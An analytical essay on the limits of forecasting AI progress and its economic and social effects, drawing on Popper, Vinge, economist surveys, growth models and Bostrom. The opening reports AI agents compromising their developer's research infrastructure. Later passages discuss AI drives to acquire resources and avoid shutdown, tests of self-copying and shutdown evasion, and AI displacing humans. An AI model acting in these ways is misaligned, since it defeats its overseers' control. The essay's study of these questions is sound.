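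People may also slow the loop on purpose. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow research as a whole. The companies are discussing broader limits. Kaplan writes that they must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, and his counterpart at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company stop at agreed levels of capability until it can monitor its models well enough. If they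 did that, forecasts based on past trends would instead overestimate progress.

Chips, electricity and the laws of physics will eventually stop the growth, so a curve that reaches infinity in five years cannot be literally right. But forecasts depend on when those limits take effect. Suppose that with q = 0.8 the acceleration stops after five doublings, and every later doubling takes as long as the fifth, about five months. After 4.5 years, capability would still have grown about 220 times, nearly ten times as much as on the exponential path. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The existence of limits is therefore a strong argument against predicting unlimited growth, but a much weaker argument for extending today's trend.

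### Popper on knowledge that does not exist yet

Popper's argument does not depend on how fast anything grows. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper set out to refute the idea that history follows laws from which we can work out the future. The central steps are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
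3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step is the controversial one. To predict a discovery in full, a person would have to say what it is, and so would already have made it. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster invents it by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub.

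Popper thought this applied to machines too, because no predictor can work out its own future results before it reaches them. If so, using an AI to forecast does not remove the problem. A powerful AI might predict what slower human researchers will find, but it would have to find it first.

But a forecaster often doesn't need to know the content of a discovery. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a range for the future price of solar modules without specifying which improvements will lower it. Dan Mayland gave a 40% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 without knowing the proof. The broad direction of research can also be predictable, because fields that attract money and talented people tend to produce discoveries. Popper accepted part of this. He said his argument allowed for many social predictions, including economic ones, and ruled out predicting history only to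 the extent that new knowledge shapes it.

Occasionally someone foresees even the effects of a discovery. In the novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined a scientist unlocking atomic energy in 1933 and a later war fought with atomic bombs. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". Wells had the physics wrong (his bombs go on exploding for days), and the match is partly his doing, because Szilard had read the novel. The novel is also one story out of a great many, and we remember it because it came true.

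The reply is weakest where the consequences depend on the details. A chart of physics discoveries up to 1935 could have supported a forecast that physicists would make more of them, but it could not have shown whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. It does, and much of the politics of the next 80 years followed from that. The economic and military effects of general AI may depend on similar details, such as whether a cheap defence exists against engineered viruses.

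Popper's argument applies to every period of history, but general AI could make it matter more by fitting more discoveries into each year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could plausibly drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Forecasting ten years ahead would then mean allowing for as much new knowledge as forecasting a hundred years ahead does now. By the same rough calculation, the skill that Tetlock's nuclear specialists showed over 25 years would be a guide to forecasting skill over only two and a half years.

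### Vinge and the chess player

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would create intelligence greater than their own, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that the old ways of thinking about the future would then stop working. He had met this problem as a young writer, when he proposed a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. By his account, the editor John W. Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is brilliant, but can't give that character plans cleverer than the author could think of.

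By the same reasoning, forecasters cannot always predict exactly what a smarter mind will do. If they could, they could do the same things themselves, and the other mind would not be smarter. If such minds make many of the decisions that shape the future, people cannot foresee that future either.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that people cannot predict the choices of a more capable agent, but he rejects the conclusion that they therefore cannot predict the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he points out that an amateur cannot predict the moves of the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, since anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. But the amateur can be very confident that Kasparov will win. Both judgments follow from the belief that Kasparov is better at steering the game towards a win.

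That confidence comes from knowing something about Kasparov that a list of his likely moves leaves out. Suppose the amateur gives a well-calibrated probability to each move Kasparov might make, and a machine then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The machine would play much worse than Kasparov, because its moves would not work together.

Chess ratings turn this into a numerical forecast. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score, on average,

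1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 400 points, that is 0.91, whatever moves either player makes.

The reply works only if the forecaster knows what the player is trying to do. In losing chess, where the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins, a strong player uses the same sort of skill to bring about the opposite result. In an ordinary game against a child, a strong player may lose on purpose. Someone who knows only that a player is very good can predict that the player will get what they want, but can predict almost nothing about what will happen.

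A general AI's goal is among the least certain things about it. Companies train AI systems to behave in certain ways, but good behaviour in training is consistent with many different goals. OpenAI did not intend its agents to compromise its own infrastructure. It also says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself and remains aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Even if that problem were solved, a forecaster would still need to know whose intentions the AI was carrying out.

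Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different aims would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any aim, just as having a queen helps with most plans in chess. If he is right, a forecaster can predict some of what a powerful AI would try to do without knowing its ultimate goal. But the forecaster still could not predict how the AI would use those resources, which is most of what matters about the long run.

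*From AGI to ASI* points out that even an intelligence far beyond the human level would be subject to the laws of physics and to known limits on what computers can calculate. We can therefore also rule out some futures without understanding how such an intelligence would think.

Chess is also a favourable example because the rules are fixed and one player is much stronger. Several AI systems of similar strength might work for rival companies or governments. Forecasting the outcome would then be more like forecasting a game between two grandmasters, where a forecaster can't predict the winner just from knowing that both players want to win.

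## From AI capability to economic and social effects

If premise 4 is right, even an economist who knew exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030 would find it hard to forecast growth, jobs and inequality, because those also depend on choices and institutions. Karger and colleagues ran a survey that comes close to testing this. They asked people to forecast the American economy twice, once taking everything into account and once assuming a given level of AI.

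### Forecasts that take AI progress as given

The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They spent an average of eight hours on the survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, along with probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030:

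| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; help in any home or factory, using robots | 14.0% |

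In the scenarios, AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues told the forecasters that the scenarios described only what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use.

The economists' median forecasts were:

| Measure | Recent figure | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
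|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their overall forecast for economic growth was barely above the recent average. They expected even AI that surpasses people at most tasks to add only about one percentage point to annual growth. The AI experts' median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was higher, but only 5.3%. Most of the forecast changes have precedents. For example, according to Karger and colleagues' summary, the richest tenth of American households last held 80% of the wealth in 1939.

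The effect on jobs would still be large. Labor force participation was 62% in early 2026 and would fall to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Economists expected it to fall to 59.2% even if AI progress was slow, so Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference, or roughly 10 million workers, to AI.

### What the scenarios leave uncertain

Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' forecasts into single distributions, which combine each economist's uncertainty with the differences between economists. With no assumption about AI, the 10th to 90th percentile range for labor force participation in 2030 is 56.9% to 65.2%. Under rapid AI progress, the range is 53.1% to 64.4% for 2030 and 44.8% to 64.7% for 2050.

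These ranges are about 8, 11 and 20 points wide. Assuming rapid AI adds three points to the width, and looking 20 years further ahead adds almost nine, so premise 1 may explain much of the widening. The top of the range hardly moves, but the chance that tens of millions of people leave the workforce grows.

Forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 all concern the same year, so differences in their uncertainty can be tied to AI progress rather than to how far ahead the forecast looks. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.49 percentage points overall, 1.36 if AI progress is slow or moderate, and 1.98 if it is rapid. Learning that AI had advanced rapidly would therefore leave economists less sure about growth than they are now.

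To find out what people disagree about, Karger and colleagues split the variance of the pooled forecasts (the square of the standard deviation) into four parts. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so the only question about AI's pace in this analysis is whether progress is rapid. For economists, the shares are:

| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
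|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome, given the pace of AI | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome, given the pace of AI | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace of AI | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace of AI | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about effects is much larger than disagreement about pace in every column. Converted back into percentage points, disagreement about effects amounts to about 4.2 points of participation in 2050, and disagreement about pace to about 0.3. A rough calculation for growth in 2030 shows why. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, the difference between those two probabilities changes the overall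 forecast by only 0.13 points. When all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

The method probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Because it merges two scenarios, an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress can appear to disagree about effects when they disagree about how fast AI will progress. This matters little for growth in 2030, since economists expected only about 0.6 points more growth under moderate progress than under slow. The problem is more serious for the 2050 figures because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who assume the same AI in 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2045, so some of the 39.7% may be disagreement about capability.

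Karger and colleagues note that people may also have interpreted the same scenario differently, for instance by assuming better or worse robots. They think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations suggest that most people who departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same direction.

Each economist's own uncertainty matters more for premise 4 than the disagreements between economists. On average, about 95% of the variance in their growth forecasts would remain after they learned whether AI progress had been rapid. But much of that variance comes from sources unrelated to AI, such as whether there will be a recession in 2029. A fairer measure is how the variance differs between scenarios, and it roughly doubles with rapid AI progress. So the survey supports premise 4, though less strongly than the 95% figure suggests.

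### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he writes that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people who expect small effects mostly expect weaker AI, and they would forecast larger effects if they expected stronger AI.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to writers who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies, also says the two sides disagree most about whether AI will start improving itself within two to ten years. The project thinks that if it does, calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

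*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), by economists at Anthropic, compared the company's staff with the American public and found some support for Cunningham. 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

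Both findings can be right, because they come from comparing different people. Most of Karger and colleagues' economists gave rapid progress a low probability, so the analysis had little disagreement about it to detect. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may leave out the people with the most extreme views. But a February 2026 survey of the LEAP panel, which asked similar questions, supports their finding. Its members gave rapid progress a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts.

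Economists may also not have imagined the AI they were told to assume. Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical charts in the survey may have drawn people's answers toward past values. Cunningham had worked on the economics of AI for two years before, as he puts it, he took general AI literally. In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), he concludes that if computers could do everything people can do, "things would go bananas". An economist who has not yet thought this through might give a forecast of 3.5% that describes the effects of a much weaker AI.

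### Small gains and explosive growth

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth vary far more than the survey's medians. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 of them, from 0.07 percentage points a year to 30. The low figure is Daron Acemoglu's, and it comes from a short calculation:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy.
2. Firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks.
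3. On these tasks, AI would save about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole ten years.

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which AI learns to do every task within 20 years. In their model, growth rises to about 18% a year, and wages eventually fall by about 85%. At that growth rate, an economy would become more than five times as large in ten years.

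AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of forecasts to three assumptions, starting with which kinds of work AI can do. Acemoglu's calculation assumes that firms automate 4.6% of tasks. If they automated all tasks, with the same savings on each, productivity would rise by about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year, which is a large increase but not explosive growth.

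The rest of the difference arises because production no longer needs people. In a textbook model where workers receive 60% of income, doubling the number of machines raises output by only about 32%, because each worker has more machines and gets less out of each one. If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output. The economy can then use the extra output to build more machines, and growth no longer depends on the number of workers. Korinek and Suh get their high growth from this replacement of scarce labour with plentiful machines. They also model a case in which harder tasks always remain for people to do, so AI never reaches full automation.

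The most important assumption is therefore whether AI ends up doing nearly all the work or leaves some essential part to people. This depends partly on AI's capability, as Cunningham would expect, and partly on economics, because models differ on how much the remaining human tasks limit growth. In GATE, a model from Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study assumed AI that surpasses people at most tasks and still expected growth of 3.5% a year.

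There are reasons for some caution about GATE's results. The model assumes a planner who sets investment to benefit everyone, and it put the best amount to spend on AI in 2025 at about $25 trillion, far more than actual spending. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on whether AI could bring fast growth, the economist Matt Clancy takes the sceptical side but grants that economic growth has accelerated before and has sometimes reached double digits. He adds that the East Asian economies that grew fastest were catching up with richer ones, and that few people think a sudden influx of intelligence caused their growth. He still sees some chance that AI could cause growth that fast. His use of the precedent seems fair, because it shows that an economy can grow at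 10% but is little evidence of whether AI would make one do so.

### Why adoption takes time

The economists in the survey most often explained their modest forecasts by the slow spread of earlier technologies, and electricity is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which saved them little. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines to suit the flow of work, but this often required putting up a new building and reorganising the staff.

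In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. It took about two more decades for motors to supply half. Someone in 1890 who knew exactly how good electric motors would become could still have been wrong by decades about when productivity would rise.

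AI may spread faster than electricity did, but forecasters disagree about how much faster. Economists estimated that workers used generative AI in about 3% of working hours in 2024. They expected this share to reach 24% in 2030 under rapid progress, so most work would still be done without AI even if AI were better at most of it. For 2050, in the same scenario, the economists' median forecast was 62% and the superforecasters' was 33%.

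In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast dates were 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues, who call it the most recent large survey of its kind as of early 2026, describe the later date as requiring deployment as well as capability. If that description is right, the 69-year gap would be another estimate of the delay, showing how long the researchers expect AI to take to spread through the economy.

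But the questions do not support that reading. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports the survey, gives the wording of both questions. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." An occupation counted as fully automatable once someone could build machines to do it, whether or not anyone did.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which also exceeded 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. Different people answered the two questions. Those asked about full automation had first considered four specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of jobs that are harder to automate. Only the other group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

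Smaller changes in wording also mattered. When researchers were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, their answers put that year 17 years away. When others were asked for the probability by fixed years, their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. The effects of general AI can hardly be easier to date than its arrival, so forecasts of those effects are subject to this instability and to further instability of their own.

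### Bottlenecks and policy

Even after AI has spread widely, the tasks it cannot do may limit growth. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half care for people, and everyone wants the two in fixed proportions. If AI takes over making the goods, all the workers can move into care, and the economy can produce twice as much of both. After that one-time gain, output grows only as fast as care does, however good AI becomes at making goods.

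The economists expected a milder version of this. Their median forecast under rapid progress is that service and care workers will grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, while skilled trades and industrial workers will fall from 13% to 8%. The public expected the service and care share to fall to 42%. Knowing only that AI would surpass people at most tasks is not enough to tell which group is right, because that share also depends on what people want other people to do for them.

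Governments will respond too, and their choice of policy may matter as much as the technology. Karger and colleagues asked economists how six policies would change the economy in 2030. If AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected a job guarantee to raise labour force participation by two percentage points and a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower it by two. That four-point gap is about twice the gap economists expected between slow and rapid AI progress.

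Politics makes the choice hard to forecast. In the survey, 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported a job guarantee. Economists gave it and the basic income less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026, but many respondents thought rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely later. A forecast of participation in 2050 therefore depends partly on future elections, and voters may see these policies very differently after losing their jobs.

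### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also influence the outcome it predicts. Moore's law began in 1965 as Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips, but it later became a target. Chipmakers and their suppliers drew up shared roadmaps showing what each part of the industry would need to have ready and when. A company that expected its rivals to meet the schedule had to invest enough to match them, which helped sustain the trend. Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may work the same way when investors who believe them pay for data centres.

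Warnings can make the outcome they describe less likely. In a study of AI risk described below, six people who had been worried about an AI catastrophe lowered their estimates of the risk. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4. AI researchers' worries could have a similar effect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. If governments did so, AI capability would also depend on politics.

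This doesn't make accurate public forecasts impossible. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can often allow for the reaction. Suppose unemployment would reach 12% if nobody forecast it, and the government responds to each point of forecast unemployment by creating enough jobs to lower the real rate by half a point. A public forecast of 12% would be wrong, because unemployment would then be 6%. A forecast of 8% would be right:

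12 − (0.5 × 8) = 8

The 0.5 is hard to estimate. Economists can estimate how a central bank reacts to an inflation forecast because it has done so many times, but no government has yet had to react to a believable forecast that AI will soon do most jobs.

### Answers about 2050, 2100 and beyond

Forecasters have nevertheless put numbers on the long run. In June and July 2026, LEAP's members considered the benefits of AI under slow and rapid progress by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert's answers included:

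| Outcome | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Under rapid progress, the experts also expected growth of 5% a year in advanced economies in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. They expected about 6% in developing economies, close to those countries' growth rate in the 2000s. Some argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing off poorer countries' usual route out of poverty. In 2025, average life satisfaction was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and no group's median forecast for 2040 was above 6.1 in any scenario.

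These answers are not settled. In mid-2025, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, and the most common choice among superforecasters was "technology of the decade", a level that includes credit cards. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question nine months later, their most common choice was "technology of the century", a level that includes electricity. Little about 2040 can have changed in nine months, so the revision shows how heavily long-run forecasts depend on recent news.

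AI researchers were also uncertain whether the effects would be good. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, and 59% of the pessimists did the same for extremely good outcomes.

If near-term evidence could settle such questions, people who disagree about 2100 should be able to name events by 2030 that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median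 worried participant spent 31.

Neither group changed its forecast much. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

One of the best short-term questions identified was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer should narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities looked even less useful.

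The 5% is a forecast based on how participants thought they would react, and people may change their minds more than they expect. The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed strongly. But the result fits premise 4, because the two sides agreed about the arrival of powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They differed over how soon AI would go far beyond that level, what goals it would develop, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Only the first of these disagreements is plainly about the pace of AI.

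The worried group and the sceptics also disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%.

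## Cases where the distant future is easier to predict

Events further in the future are not always harder to predict, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). In his example, it may be very hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but clear that she will have reached her destination after five hours. Similarly, nobody can say whether Chicago will be warmer in three weeks than it is today, but we can predict that July 2050 will be warmer there than January 2050.

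Both cases count against premise 1, which says that forecasts become less accurate further into the future. If general AI has an equivalent of the seasons or the destination, some of its effects could be easier to forecast over centuries than over the next ten years.

### Weather and climate

Weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks because of sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which means that two almost identical states of the atmosphere soon develop into quite different weather. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at size e, doubles every T days, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size E. The forecast then lasts for

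T × log₂(E/e) days

If better instruments make the initial error e a thousand times smaller, the forecast lasts T × log₂(1,000) days longer, or about ten doubling times, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz said in 1972 that errors in the position and strength of large storm systems double about every three days. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by about a month, and adding a second month requires another thousandfold improvement.

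Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* why even this is too generous. Errors in single clouds double faster than errors in storms, and errors in the eddies inside clouds double faster still. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km across in the best global models, and treat each box as uniform. Suppose such a model forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but the remaining errors are in finer details and double twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days. After ten halvings the boxes are about 10 metres across and the forecast lasts 13.99 days, and no finite number of further halvings would extend it to 14.

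Researchers still dispute how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) adjusted the starting conditions of the AI weather model GraphCast until its forecasts matched the weather that had followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the method requires knowing the later weather. The same adjusted conditions also reduced another AI model's errors by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment had probably compensated for flaws in GraphCast.

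AI weather models are also a doubtful guide to this limit, because they tend to lack the butterfly effect, the very fast growth of very small errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four recent models did not reproduce it well. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes, and argue that the omission is also why the models forecast so well. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time stayed skilful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, errors grew more as they do in the real atmosphere, but the forecasts stayed skilful for only two days. That version also takes 24 times as many steps, which gives the model's own errors more chances to build up. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, a forecaster who wants only the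 broad pattern can do better by leaving out the detail.

Climate forecasts go further in this direction, predicting averages instead of the weather on individual days. Suppose the temperature on a January day typically differs from the January norm by 5°C, and that a month contains about ten independent spells of weather. The monthly average then typically differs from the norm by 5/√10, or about 1.6°C. Chicago's July is more than 25°C warmer than its January, so the seasonal difference caused by the Earth's tilt is much larger than the random variation in monthly averages. Climate scientists can likewise estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet without forecasting individual storms.

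Climate scientists cannot say how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so they make a separate forecast for each of several emissions scenarios. Bostrom quotes estimates from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for warming by the end of this century, which ran from 1.8°C in the lowest of six scenarios (with a range of 1.1 to 2.9) to 4.0°C in the highest (2.4 to 6.4). Much of the difference between these forecasts depends on politics and economic growth.

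An outside constraint is most useful for predicting a system's distant future when the system cannot change it. Weather, for example, does not change the tilt of the Earth. General AI could not change the laws of physics, but it could change many of the things that now keep societies stable, such as the need for human workers and soldiers.

### Physical limits

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing power available for AI, including gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Ten more years at that pace would multiply the total by 10 billion. A forecaster cannot say when this growth will slow, but can be sure that parts of the trend will end. Suppose companies now spend $500 billion a year on AI hardware. Six more years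 of growth at 2.5 times a year would take spending to about $122 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. AI could make the economy grow faster, but the economy would eventually have to grow 2.5-fold every year to keep the trend going. A forecast that spending will have stopped growing at this rate by 2040 is therefore much safer than a forecast that it will stop next year.

Energy sets a more distant limit. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years. If it doubled every year, it would get there in 44 years. The speed of light sets an equally firm limit, since nothing that leaves Earth today can be more than a thousand light years away in a thousand years.

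These limits rule out a great deal but leave an enormous range. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney considers two futures in which people settle other stars. In one, the average star supports 300 million people living much as people do now. In the other, computers use most of each star's energy to run simulated minds, and the average star supports the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives, about 30 million billion times as many. Physics seems to permit both, so we can predict almost nothing about what life will be like from these limits alone.

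### Many paths to one place

Bostrom suggests that technology may develop like a traveller whose likely routes all lead to the same town. Under his technological completion conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Neglecting a line of research only delays it, because progress in other fields eventually makes the neglected work easy. If general AI is possible, the conjecture implies that someone will build it unless development stops.

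Forecasts of general AI have something of this shape. The rough probabilities below combine the median expert's answers to the Forecasting Research Institute about whether general AI will arrive this century and, if so, when. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), where lower is better:

| General AI exists before | Probability | Expected Brier score |
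|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 2050 | 40% | 0.24 |
| 2065 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 2100 | 80% | 0.16 |

Whether general AI will have arrived by a given date gets harder to predict as the date approaches the middle of the century, then easier again. This is partly due to the word "by", since the chance that something has happened by a date can only rise as the date gets later. But the wording is reasonable, and whether general AI ever arrives matters as much as when.

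Bostrom applies the same thinking to civilisation as a whole, sorting possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a lasting plateau near today's level, and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has radically changed human life. Repeated collapse and recovery is unlikely to continue forever. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending in extinction or a breakthrough to the posthuman level, the chance of the pattern lasting 50 cycles would be about 0.5%. A plateau is also unlikely to last forever, though Bostrom thinks it could last longer, for instance under a very stable government with strong powers of surveillance. Over a long enough period, humanity will most likely have either gone extinct or reached the posthuman condition.

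The conjecture could fail because some capabilities may be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to develop, perhaps because they need enormously complex systems that nobody can build and test in parts. It could also fail if development stops, through a catastrophe or by choice. Bostrom thinks a deliberate halt is unlikely to last, because every country would have to join and none could ever leave. That is a strong reason to doubt a permanent halt, but even a 50-year halt would make most forecasts for this century wrong.

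Bostrom admits the bigger weakness, which is that having a capability does not determine how, or whether, people will use it. The results may depend on which technologies come first and on the laws and institutions in place when they arrive. A forecaster might be right that general AI will exist in 2100, as an amateur can be right that Kasparov will win, and still not know who will control it. Bostrom's argument avoids the problem in premise 3, since a faster or slower trend changes only the date, but it does little to address premise 4.

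### Lock-in

General AI might also make the future more predictable by stopping it from changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman develop this argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Human institutions drift because their members die and successors hold different views, but a computer system need not age, and its owners can restore it from a copy. A version of the argument that would support a forecast has four premises:

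1. Computers can preserve a detailed record of an institution's values for as long as the institution lasts.
2. People can build general AI that reliably pursues those values, even in situations its designers never imagined.
3. An institution run by such AI could protect itself against rebellion, disaster and rivals.
4. Someone with enough power will set up such an institution.

If all four premises are true, some institution could keep the same values for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this would be feasible. Their claim doesn't depend on the fourth premise, but a prediction that it will happen does.

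Preserving the record is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps seven copies, each with a 1% chance of damage in any year, and repairs damaged copies every year from the majority. It loses the record only if at least four copies fail in the same year, which would happen about once in 3 million years if the copies fail independently. But adding copies does not help against a war or software flaw that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of destroying them all. Even if the record is perfectly preserved, its interpretation can change, just as judges disagree about a constitution that nobody has altered. The usual reply is to store the original AI as well and ask it what the words meant.

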